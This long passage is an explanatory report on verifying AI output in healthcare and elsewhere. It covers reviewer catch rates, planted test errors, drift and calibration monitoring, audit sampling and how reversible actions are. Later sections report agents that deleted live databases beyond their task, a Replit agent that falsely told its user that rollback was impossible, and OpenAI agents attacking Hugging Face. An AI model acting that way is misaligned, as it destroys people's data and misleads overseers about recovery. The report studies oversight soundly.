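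In a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,934 participants, by contrast, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. They found more even though cancer is rarer in screening than errors are in the clinic's drafts. Sánchez explains that in this kind of task, the system flags findings in an image, so the radiologist knows where to look. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

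The *JAMA* argument therefore depends on the task and on whether the AI alone has been shown to do better at it. A test on written cases doesn't show that the AI does better when a patient's message leaves out important details. Either way, the clinic can limit the damage by asking the nurse to record what she thinks is wrong whenever she changes the medical content of a draft, and by having a colleague read a sample of those changes.

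### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The clinic can test how well its nurses catch errors by putting a draft with a known error in the queue each day and seeing whether the nurse holds it. If she sends it, the software has to stop the message before it reaches a patient, much as Anthropic's vendor made sure that approving the dangerous command did nothing.

Suppose the clinic plants 30 errors in 30 days and the nurses catch ten. The best estimate of their catch rate is 33%, with a 95% range from 17% to 53%. The clinic can then estimate how many real errors it has:

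real errors = real errors caught / catch rate on planted errors

If the nurses caught 80 real errors in the same month, there were probably about 240 in total, or eight a day, and about 160 went out uncorrected. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the total could be anywhere from about 150 to about 460. Without the planted drafts, the clinic would know only that its nurses had caught 80 errors, which might be nearly all of them.

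The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If a technician makes them by changing doses, the nurses may catch most of them and still miss drafts that falsely reassure patients about chest pain. It is better to copy errors that patients or doctors have reported and to count each type separately, though this takes more planted drafts to reach the same precision. The test will still omit errors that no one has discovered.

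The number of planted drafts also matters. At one a day, about 99 of every 100 drafts the nurses read are still correct. Planting 50 a day would give a precise answer within a week, but it would raise the share of wrong drafts from 0.8% to 5.6%, and the nurses might catch a larger share of them simply because they saw errors more often. The result would then be hard to apply to ordinary days, as it is with Biro's experiment.

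Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers alert, since they would expect to find something, but neither Biro's experiment nor Anthropic's tested that. The practice is worth adopting just to measure the catch rate, provided that the clinic tells its nurses about it and doesn't punish them for single misses.

### Warnings, first judgments and sources

A targeted warning has the most direct evidence of the remedies meant to raise the catch rate. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case. The light's colour was based on the average accuracy rating that three unrelated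 AI models gave the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain, but the trial tested both aids together, so it can't show which one worked. The trial's advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than the clinic's drafts are. The traffic light is also an AI checker. If all three models share a mistake, the nurse will see a green light and may trust the draft more than she would have without it.

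A second idea is to have the nurse record how urgent a message is before she sees the draft. For example, she might read a patient's message about leg pain and choose between "today", "this week" and "routine". The software then shows her the draft, and holds it if the advice is less urgent than her choice. She no longer has to notice the mismatch herself, and the draft can't influence her first reading. This would probably have helped with the blood clot and the ketoacidosis in Biro's experiment, where the patients' messages contained the warning signs. It wouldn't have helped with the misspelled medicine.

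The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the system, but this is part of a conceptual framework, not a tested intervention. The emergency physicians in Seoul had in effect judged each case first, and most of them caught the invented splint, but Song and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the drafts without first judging the cases. Judging every message first also takes time, so the clinic might do this only for messages about symptoms.

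Of these remedies, showing sources requires the least effort from the reviewer. After their study, Small and colleagues worked with the supplier to link each fact in a draft to the clinical note it came from. They don't report testing whether the links help doctors catch errors. There is some reason to think they would, since people defer more to answers that are hard to verify and a link makes verification easier. But a reviewer still has to open the link and compare the details. The lawyers whose court filing cited an article with the wrong title and authors missed the errors even though they had a working link to it.

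An explanation, unlike a source, gives the nurse nothing independent to check the output against. If the system adds "the pain is probably muscular because it followed exercise", that argument comes from the same model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Neither explanations nor sources reveal omissions, because a draft that never mentions ketoacidosis has no sentence about it to explain or link to a source.

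### Blame without the means

Critics of human review object that it can shift blame for errors onto people who had little chance of catching them. Suppose the clinic requires a nurse to approve every draft, and one of the approved replies harms a patient. Sánchez writes that an identified clinician is responsible for an unaided judgment, whereas responsibility for an algorithm's advice is spread among its developers, the organisation that deploys it and its users. The nurse is the easiest of these to identify because her name is on the reply. The managers who chose the system and set her workload may then conclude that the safeguard was sound and that she failed to apply it. Norman similarly complained that people blamed the loss of the space probe on a slip and overlooked the design that made the slip so serious.

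Holding reviewers responsible has some merit. It gives them a reason to read carefully, and patients are entitled to an answer from a person. It also seems fair when checking is easy. A lawyer who files an invented court decision could have looked it up in a minute and had a professional duty to do so.

The nurse's position is different if most careful nurses would miss the error. To find out, the clinic can plant the same error in a draft and give it to several nurses under ordinary conditions, with the usual records and time. If nearly all of them catch it, a nurse who missed it may have been careless. If three-quarters miss it, as the physicians in Biro's study did with the child's ketoacidosis, disciplining one nurse won't protect the next patient.

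A reviewer who is held responsible for the output also needs the authority to act on a doubt. The nurse must be able to hold a draft or switch off drafting for a whole type of question without her manager counting the delay against her. She should also see the results of the planted tests, so that she knows which errors she tends to miss. If those results show that nurses miss most of the dangerous replies about symptoms, and the managers keep the arrangement anyway, the managers are mainly responsible for those replies.

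## Monitoring a deployed system over time

The checking program, the second AI system and the nurse each check one draft at a time, so they can stop a wrong reply, but none of them would detect that wrong replies had become more common. Suppose the clinic's system begins to write 16 falsely reassuring replies a day instead of eight. Each looks like the earlier ones, and the program has nothing to compare them with, so it still stops 12 drafts a day, and the log the practice manager reads on Friday looks normal. But the system now makes 28 errors a day, so the program's catch rate has fallen from 60% to 43%, even though nobody has changed the program.

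The third premise, that checkers catch enough errors, can therefore stop being true within a few months. To detect this, someone has to estimate the error rate repeatedly and compare each estimate with the earlier ones.

### Drift and the wait for outcomes

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy over time caused by changes in its data or surroundings. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, distinguishes two common causes. In data drift, the inputs become different from those the model learned from, as when flu season fills the clinic's inbox with questions about fever. In concept drift, the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, if a new guideline changes who should have a vaccine, last year's correct reply becomes wrong.

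Patients' outcomes arrive late, and Naveed and colleagues note that the right answers are often unavailable while a system is running. Engineers therefore monitor the inputs and the mix of outputs instead. The clinic could track the share of drafts that tell a patient to come in today. If it drops from 8% to 4% within a month, either fewer patients need to be seen that day or the system is missing some who do, and a nurse would have to read some drafts to find out which.

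Many clinical systems estimate a risk instead of writing text, and their accuracy has two parts, ranking and calibration. Researchers usually measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the estimated risks match what happens. Of the patients whom a well-calibrated model puts at 20% risk, about 20% have the outcome.

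A model's calibration can worsen without changing how it ranks patients. If the model halved every risk estimate, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same. But a ward that reviews everyone above 10% would miss the patients whose estimates should have been between 10% and 20%.

To measure calibration, statisticians compare predictions with outcomes by fitting the line

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

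where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The number b is the calibration slope. It should be 1, and a should be 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and a at 0, patients whom the model puts at 80% really have a risk of about 73%, and those it puts at 5% have a risk of about 11%.

### Four systems that nobody changed

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. During that time nobody retrained them, changed their thresholds or used them for a new purpose. System A estimated the risk that a hospital patient would need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B estimated the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supported diagnosis in specialist clinics, and System D used CT and MRI scans to predict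 bad outcomes within 30 days.

| System | Calibration slope: before release, first six months, later | AUROC: before release, first six months, later | Usual wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1 to 3 days |
| B | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 3 to 14 days |
| C | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 7 to 30 days |

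All four systems met their targets before release and then got worse. System A's ranking slipped only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, so a hospital that tracked ranking alone would have had little reason to worry. By then, its calibration slope had already fallen well outside its original margin of error. Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail first. The evidence is good for Systems A and B, but in C and D the early drop in slope was within the margin of error, and D's ranking started to slip just as early.

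Waiting for outcomes would have made the decline harder to detect. A confirmed diagnosis usually took up to eight weeks, and at its average rate System C made between 7,000 and 10,000 predictions in that time. But the hospital's computers could record immediately whether an input was missing or late. In all four systems, calibration was worse in periods when more inputs, such as recent vital signs or pending laboratory results, were missing. Late data was also linked to worse calibration in three of the four. Changes in patient demographics were not clearly linked to calibration in any of them.

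The clinic's outdated medication list was a case of late data. A monitor that recorded the list's age would have shown, before any patient called, that it was several days old, without anyone having to judge a reply.

The study covers only one organisation and has only one author. Because it is observational, it can't show that missing inputs caused the decline. Kopanitsa reports how strongly the signals were associated with poor calibration, but not how often an alarm based on them would have sounded in time or gone off needlessly.

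Outcomes can also mislead once staff act on the predictions. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient recovers, the record shows a high predicted risk and no sepsis, as if the model had been wrong. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback but does not model it. This feedback might explain part of the results, since systems A and B, which prompted staff to act most directly, also lost the most calibration, and some of that loss may have occurred because they were helping.

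### Reading 50 replies a day

The clinic's system doesn't estimate risks, so the clinic can't check calibration and has to measure accuracy by reading replies. This example leaves out the checking program, so every draft goes out. Each evening a nurse picks 50 of the day's 1,000 replies at random and compares them with the patients' messages and records. Over ten days she reads 500 replies, and she should find about 10 errors if the error rate is 2%, or about 20 if it doubles to 4%.

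The count will vary by chance, so the manager needs a cut-off. When the expected number of errors is m, the chance of finding exactly k is close to

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Adding this up for every k from the cut-off upwards gives the chance of an alarm.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in ten days (2% error rate) | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubling in ten days (4% error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
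| 14 errors | 14% | About five a year | 93% |
| 17 errors | 3% | About one a year | 78% |
| 20 errors | 0.3% | About one in eight years | 53% |

An alarm at 17 seems a reasonable compromise, but by the time it sounds, the clinic has sent 400 wrong replies instead of 200. The nurse has to see about ten extra errors before a doubling stands out, and because she reads one reply in 20, about 200 extra errors have to happen first. If she read 100 replies a day, she would have her 500 in five days and the clinic would send about 100 extra wrong replies. At three minutes a reply, the reading would take five hours a day instead of two and a half.

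The same calculation applies when the checking program is back in use and only eight wrong replies a day go out. The nurse would need about 25 days to find ten of them, and if their number doubled, the clinic would again send about 200 extra wrong replies before the alarm. All these figures assume the nurse recognises every error she reads. If she caught only a third of them, as the physicians in Biro's study did, she would almost never count 17.

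Sampling at random from all replies also makes it harder to detect a problem that affects only one kind of message. Suppose a fifth of the messages concern medication, and their error rate triples to 6% while the rate for other messages stays at 2%. The overall rate rises only to 2.8%, and the chance of an alarm in ten days is 24%. If the nurse instead read 50 medication replies a day, she would expect to find 30 errors in those ten days, and an alarm set to go off at 17 would almost certainly do so. It makes sense to reserve part of the sample for the replies that could do the most harm.

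### A running score instead of fixed windows

Fixed ten-day windows waste some of the evidence. If the error rate doubles halfway through a window, the nurse will find 15 errors in it on average, and the chance of an alarm is only 34%. The count then restarts at zero in the next window. The manager could check the last ten days every day, but the extra checks would cause more false alarms.

A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, adds up evidence as it comes in. The clinic could run one as a score. Each correct reply subtracts one point, each wrong reply adds 34, and the score never drops below zero. At a 2% error rate, 100 replies contain about two errors, which add 68 points, while the 98 correct replies subtract 98, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, the errors add 136 points and the correct replies subtract 96, so the score climbs by about 40 for every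 100 replies read. The clinic investigates when the score reaches 230.

With 50 replies a day, this chart gives about one false alarm a year, the same as the fixed windows with a cut-off of 17. It takes about nine days on average to signal a doubling of the error rate, while the fixed windows take about 13, allowing for doublings that start mid-window and windows that miss them. The earlier signal prevents about 80 wrong replies. The chart is also much quicker to detect a large rise in errors. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the score would usually reach 230 in about two days, while a manager who counted only at the end of each window might wait ten.

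The number 34 suits a doubling from 2%. After a small rise, such as to 2.5%, the score would still drift downwards most of the time, and the chart would take more than two months on average to signal the rise.

### Audits of notes and X-rays

Hospitals have audited samples of AI-written text. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used a system that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. They produced 7,545 notes in two months and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. Omissions were the most common error, found in 18% of the rated drafts, followed by invented content in 11.5%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician judged that an error could have done serious harm if left uncorrected.

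If those 356 drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained such an error, with a 95% range from about 260 to 620. They may not have been, because the physicians were volunteers who each rated notes from their own appointments, and the sample was not random. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but most physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite repeated reminders. An audit that relies on busy volunteers may shrink just when staff have got used to the system.

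Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how much physicians edit their drafts, which the supplier's software can measure without extra work. The physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of the notes untouched. But if edits fall by half, the drafts may have improved or the physicians may have stopped reading them, and only an audit can distinguish between these explanations.

The physicians in that pilot still had to approve each note. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI system report the X-rays it finds normal without a radiologist's approval, so that radiologists read only the rest. Hospitals now check the quality of reporting partly through discrepancy audits, which look for disagreements between readers. These audits couldn't check the AI system's normal reports, because no radiologist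 would have read the same X-rays. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random selection of them. They don't think hospitals can rely on reports of harm instead, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

They don't say how many X-rays to reread, but the clinic's arithmetic gives an idea. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the system recognises 99% of those but only half of the normal ones. These figures are close to what studies have reported for systems tuned to miss very little. The system would then report 304 X-rays as normal, four of them wrongly. Radiologists would have to reread about 760 of its normal reports to find ten misses. If they reread one in 20, the hospital would need to take about 50,000 X-rays to find that many. If the miss rate doubled, the system would miss about 200 extra abnormalities before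 the change became clear.

The rereading would work better if the films were mixed unmarked into the radiologists' ordinary lists, since reviewers miss more errors when they expect few. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only suspicious films may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and mixing the films could also help with that. Nobody has tested the design in the UK, where the law still requires a person to sign off each report. Doctors also disagree about what counts as a normal X-ray, especially in older patients with chronic disease, so some of the "misses" would be differences of opinion.

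### Rules for a model that keeps changing

Some developers retrain their models as new data come in. Retraining can correct drift, but it can also introduce new errors, so someone has to decide each time whether to release the new version. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this decision, meant for medical AI. The rules separate the question of whether the new version is fit for release from the question of whether the version already in use is still safe.

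For the first question, AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed set of past cases and goes down a list of conditions until one applies. In a test with a sepsis model, the main conditions used sensitivity, the share of sepsis patients that the model flags, and specificity, the share of other patients that it correctly does not flag.

| Condition, in order | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity is below 0.65 | Reject |
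| Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 lower than the first version's | Clinical review |
| The new data differ moderately from the old | Conditional approval |
| None of these | Approve |

A separate alarm covers the second question. It sounds when the released version appears to be at risk, for example because it fails on new data that differ greatly from the old. AEGIS can therefore approve a new version while sounding the alarm for the released one. This happened in one round when the researchers fed in 100 records with grossly distorted values. The new version still did well on the fixed set, but the released version had failed on the distorted records. In the last round they added 25,000 corrupted records. Sensitivity fell to 0.428, and AEGIS both rejected the new version and sounded the alarm. The AUROC in that round was 0.912, hardly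 lower than the first version's 0.922. A developer who watched only the AUROC would not have noticed that the model missed more than half of the sepsis patients, which supports Kopanitsa's warning about that measure.

The sepsis test had 11 rounds and produced all four decisions, but the researchers had designed the later rounds to produce them. They acknowledge that the test shows that the rules work as written, but shows little about how well AEGIS would detect unplanned problems. They ran a fairer test of one component, the drift score, which compares 34 inputs in a new batch of patients with the same inputs in a reference group. The score rises from 0 to 1 as more inputs differ, and 0.30 counts as moderate drift. The researchers drew 100 batches of each size from the same hospital as the reference group, and 100 from a different hospital.

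| Patients in a batch | Chance that a batch from the other hospital scores higher than one from the same hospital | Batches from the other hospital that reach 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 82% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 11% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |

No batch from the same hospital reached 0.30, so the false-alarm rate for each batch size is probably below 3%. However, the score signalled reliably only with about 500 patients. The clinic gets 500 messages in half a day, but an intensive care unit that admits ten patients a day would take 50 days to reach that number. The middle column suggests that a lower cut-off could have worked with 100 patients, though someone would have to choose it before seeing the other hospital's data.

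A high drift score also doesn't mean a model has become worse. When the researchers added the second hospital's data in the sepsis test, the score rose to 0.412, which is consistent with 14 of the 34 inputs having changed. Yet the new version's sensitivity rose from 0.753 to 0.809, while its specificity fell from 0.929 to 0.881. The score could also stay low while a model gets worse, because it covers only inputs, one at a time, and would not detect concept drift, such as a change in how doctors define sepsis.

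In a second test, Afdideh and colleagues applied a simpler version of the rules to a model that outlines brain tumours in scans, using real differences between groups of patients. AEGIS approved five of 12 new versions, two of them with an alarm, and rejected seven. It rejected the last five because they scored lower than the best released version, which scored 0.742 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the outlines matched. One of those five rejected versions scored 0.723. Individual patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.31, and the rule did not allow for chance variation, so it may have rejected a version that was just as good.

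Both tests used old data. The sepsis model used data from each patient's entire stay in intensive care, which a model in real use could not do. The researchers call all their thresholds illustrative, and they didn't measure how much staff time the reviews and alarms would take.

### How many hospitals monitor

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 58.1% of "the hospitals" carried out evaluation and monitoring after implementation in 2024, a figure often used to show how common monitoring is in American hospitals. It is based on an American Hospital Association survey, usually answered by a hospital's chief information officer. The 58.1% is probably a share of hospitals that use machine learning, since the passage is about them. About three-quarters of hospitals used it, so the share of all hospitals would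 be around 44%.

The survey question was also broad. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which also uses the association's data, explains that hospitals reported what proportion of their predictive AI they had evaluated in this way, and that its researchers counted those that answered "most" or "all". A hospital could therefore count as monitoring without evaluating all its models. The figure also doesn't show how often hospitals evaluated their models or whether they changed anything as a result, so it can't be used to determine how many had a working verification loop. The answers are self-reported, and 44.7% of hospitals didn't complete the survey. Huang and colleagues adjusted for the size, location and other known features of those hospitals, but not for how carefully they run their AI.

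*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies relevant to how American hospitals govern AI and found evidence of too little continuous monitoring.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. According to the article, nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The article is a short news item that doesn't name the review. Its headline goes further than its evidence, because a study that doesn't report such oversight may still have had it. Even if the 12 were a random sample of deployments and none had such oversight, the true share of deployments with it could be as high as 22%.

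The two numbers are compatible because a hospital's technical staff can track a model's accuracy without any formal role for the doctors who use it. Such a hospital would count among the 58.1% and still fit the pattern that Yesil describes.

National reporting systems are a poor substitute for monitoring the deployed system. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events that the US regulator's database recorded for AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Drift doesn't count as an adverse event in that database, so a hospital whose model is slowly getting worse has nothing to report until a patient is harmed and someone connects the harm to the model.

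Research on monitoring in live use is also limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 studies of how clinical AI was evaluated after development. Only some of them followed systems in live use. Most of that direct evidence came from rich countries, and radiology was studied far more than other fields. The review excluded suppliers' documents and hospitals' internal reports, so it probably missed some monitoring. In the included studies, monitoring was more useful where staff had an agreed way to correct the problems it revealed.

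## Catching an error before it does lasting harm

The clinic's evening sample takes about ten days to reveal that the error rate has doubled. That protects later patients, but not the ones who have already acted on a wrong reply. The fourth premise is that checkers catch errors before they do lasting harm, which requires that

detection delay + response time < time to lasting harm

The response time runs from the discovery of the error until someone stops or reverses its effects. The time to lasting harm runs from the error itself until it causes irreversible harm. The figures in these four cases are invented.

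| Error | Detection delay | Response time | Time to lasting harm | Caught in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose in a reply that the clinic holds for 30 minutes | 20 minutes, when a nurse reads it | 2 minutes to correct it | More than 30 minutes | Yes |
| The same reply, sent at once | Two weeks, when the patient calls | 10 minutes to correct the advice | 9 hours, when she takes a second tablet | No |
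| Payment to the wrong account | 18 hours, when an accountant checks the books | Days, if the bank can recover it at all | 2 hours, when the recipient withdraws the money | No |
| Deleted file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days | 10 days, when someone needs it | 5 minutes to restore it | 30 days, when the bin empties | Yes |

Faster detection could prevent harm to the patient in the second row. If a nurse found the reply in her evening sample at six, she would have an hour to phone before the patient took the tablet at seven. But she reads only one reply in 20, so she would probably never see it. A faster bank wouldn't help with the payment, because even an instant reversal would come 16 hours after the money had gone.

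Average review times can be misleading. Suppose the software sends any held draft that is still unread after 30 minutes. If nurses take 20 minutes on average to read a held draft but more than 30 minutes one time in ten, one held draft in ten would go out unchecked.

### What people can undo

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, as with moving a file to the recycle bin. It is compensable if the earlier state is gone but a further action can make up for the loss, such as refunding a customer whose parcel went to the wrong address. It is irreversible if neither is possible, as when someone has swallowed a tablet or a stranger has read a confidential record.

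An action can become harder to reverse with time. The deleted file can be restored for 30 days and may be unrecoverable after that. The payment can be reversed until the bank sends it, and after that the payer depends on the recipient's cooperation. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a tool for rewinding changes made by AI agents, warns that bank transfers and other actions outside an organisation's own control are harder to undo. The tool works from snapshots of the organisation's files and databases, which can't recover money that has moved to someone else's account.

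### Five ways to gain time

A holding period delays an action's permanent effect, which gives people that much longer to catch an error before it does lasting harm. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the hosting company Railway now keeps deleted data for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo the deletion. This only helps if someone notices in time. If an AI agent deletes a database at five on Friday afternoon, the data is gone by five on Sunday, and a business that closes at weekends won't find out until Monday. A holding period therefore has to be longer than the longest time staff normally leave the system unattended.

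A confirmation step requires a person to approve an action before it happens. If that person spots the error, the detection delay is effectively zero. CJ Combs, a consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, added this step to an agent that books sales meetings, so it shows the user the proposed schedule and asks them to confirm it. But people who are asked to confirm everything soon stop reading, as most of Anthropic's testers apparently did when they approved dangerous commands. An organisation should save confirmations for the few actions it can't easily reverse.

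Releasing a new version to a few users first reduces the number of people an error can reach before anyone detects it, though it doesn't speed up detection. Suppose the clinic lets a new model answer 50 messages a day while the old one answers the other 950, and the nurse reads those 50 replies instead of her usual sample. If the new model errs twice as often, she still needs about ten days to see ten extra errors. But only ten extra errors will have happened by then, compared with about 200 if the clinic had switched every patient at once. When harm adds up across patients, a staged release lengthens the time until the total becomes serious. It doesn't give any one of the 50 patients more time before an error harms them, and it can miss rare errors. An error that occurs once in 10,000 replies would take 200 days to appear on average.

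A volume limit caps how many actions a system can take, or how much money it can spend, before a person has to allow more. When harm builds up steadily,

harm before the stop = harm per minute × (detection delay + response time)

Suppose a shop's AI system is allowed to issue up to $5,000 in refunds an hour, and a fault makes it pay out $1,000 a minute. The limit stops the refunds after five minutes, even if the manager doesn't check until the end of the hour. She can also tell that something is wrong from how early the system reached the limit. A limit like this doesn't protect against a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database.

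An organisation can reverse a deletion for as long as it keeps a backup. The backup has to be stored where whatever destroys the original can't also destroy it, and kept for longer than it takes to notice an error. If an AI system has been corrupting a clinic's records for six weeks and the clinic keeps only 30 days of backups, every backup contains some of the damage. Restoring a backup also erases any correct work done since it was made. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests a more precise method to IT Brew, in which an ordinary script makes the critical change and saves an "undo file" describing the original state or the steps needed to restore it.

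### Two deleted databases

Replit is an online service where people build software by instructing an AI agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr reports that the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and that Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. Lemkin hadn't realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data.

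The agent then gave Lemkin the false answer that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores data to an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on July 18, in a post reproduced by LatestLY. The agent's answer had nearly kept him from recovering the data. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but Replit's spokesperson told IT Brew that saved checkpoints had made it possible, as Lemkin's post also suggests. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes.

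PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of its live database to April 24, 2026. The company's founder, Crane, gave his account just over 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had trouble with a login while working on a test version of the software. It tried to fix this by deleting a virtual disk at Railway, which turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and required no confirmation. The backups that PocketOS knew about were on the same disk.

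Crane restored a three-month-old copy. By then it was Saturday, and drivers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 post announcing that Railway had recovered the data, and describes the recovery in its own words as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab confirms that the customer got everything back. He explains that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups for all customers, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

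| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent could delete live data | Testing and live use shared one database | It found an access key with far wider powers than its owner realised |
| Who could restore the data | The customer | Only the hosting company |
| What delayed recovery | The agent's false answer | Uncertainty about whether usable backups existed |
| When the customer announced recovery | The day he reported the deletion | Three days after the deletion |
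| What came back | The database | All the data, according to Railway |

Neither company permanently lost its database. Lemkin could restore his data himself, but Crane had to wait for his supplier, Railway, which recovered the data too late to help the rental firms' Saturday customers.

Crane also couldn't have counted on getting the data back. In a support thread called *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked Railway to recover a disk deleted through the same programming interface on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Abdelwahab doesn't discuss this case, so it is unclear why the outcomes differed.

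Railway already had a 48-hour holding period, but only for disks deleted through its website. Cursor's agent used the programming interface, which had no such delay. Railway has since extended the holding period to all disk deletions, but this doesn't cover every way to lose data. A reply in another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, distinguishes deleting a whole disk, which Railway can reverse from a snapshot, from erasing data with a command inside the database.

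Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the name of the disk, would probably fail this test because an agent can do that too. A text message to the owner's phone would be better, as long as the agent can't read it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Sometimes harm builds up too fast for people to respond. Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of the country's share trading. On August 1, 2012, its automated trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and the company lost over $460 million. The system wasn't AI, but its speed created the same problem. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted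 the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight had written new code for a trading programme that opened that morning. A technician copied it to seven of the company's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained code Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete. Engineers had moved the counting step in 2005 without retesting the old code. When the new orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending trades to the market after they were complete.

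Knight had installed the new code in stages over several days. A staged release needs real use at each stage to reveal problems on a small scale, but the orders that would use this code didn't start until August 1.

The company also had an early warning. Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If staff had acted on the first one, they would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the server before the faulty trading began.

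When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a limit of $2 million, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limit, raise an alarm or stop the orders. Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident, and its technicians looked for the cause while the system went on trading.

By the end, Knight had unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate they grew, these positions would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second, so only an automatic stop could have enforced it.

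The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had grown at a steady rate, disconnecting the system even after five minutes would have saved about $400 million, though the real saving would have depended on share prices. Staff could have done this without knowing what was wrong. When harm is growing this quickly, they need to stop the system first and find the cause afterwards.

### Nine days and twelve weeks

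Two incidents in 2026 had much longer delays. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on July 11 to 13. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of agent actions from as early as July 9. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, so even an instant response from OpenAI couldn't have interrupted it.

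According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later promised to shorten the delay by alerting staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pausing work automatically if nobody resolves it. An alert within half an hour would have been early enough to prevent most of an attack that lasted two days. But the promise only covers problems that OpenAI's monitoring detects, and it isn't yet evidence that the monitoring works.

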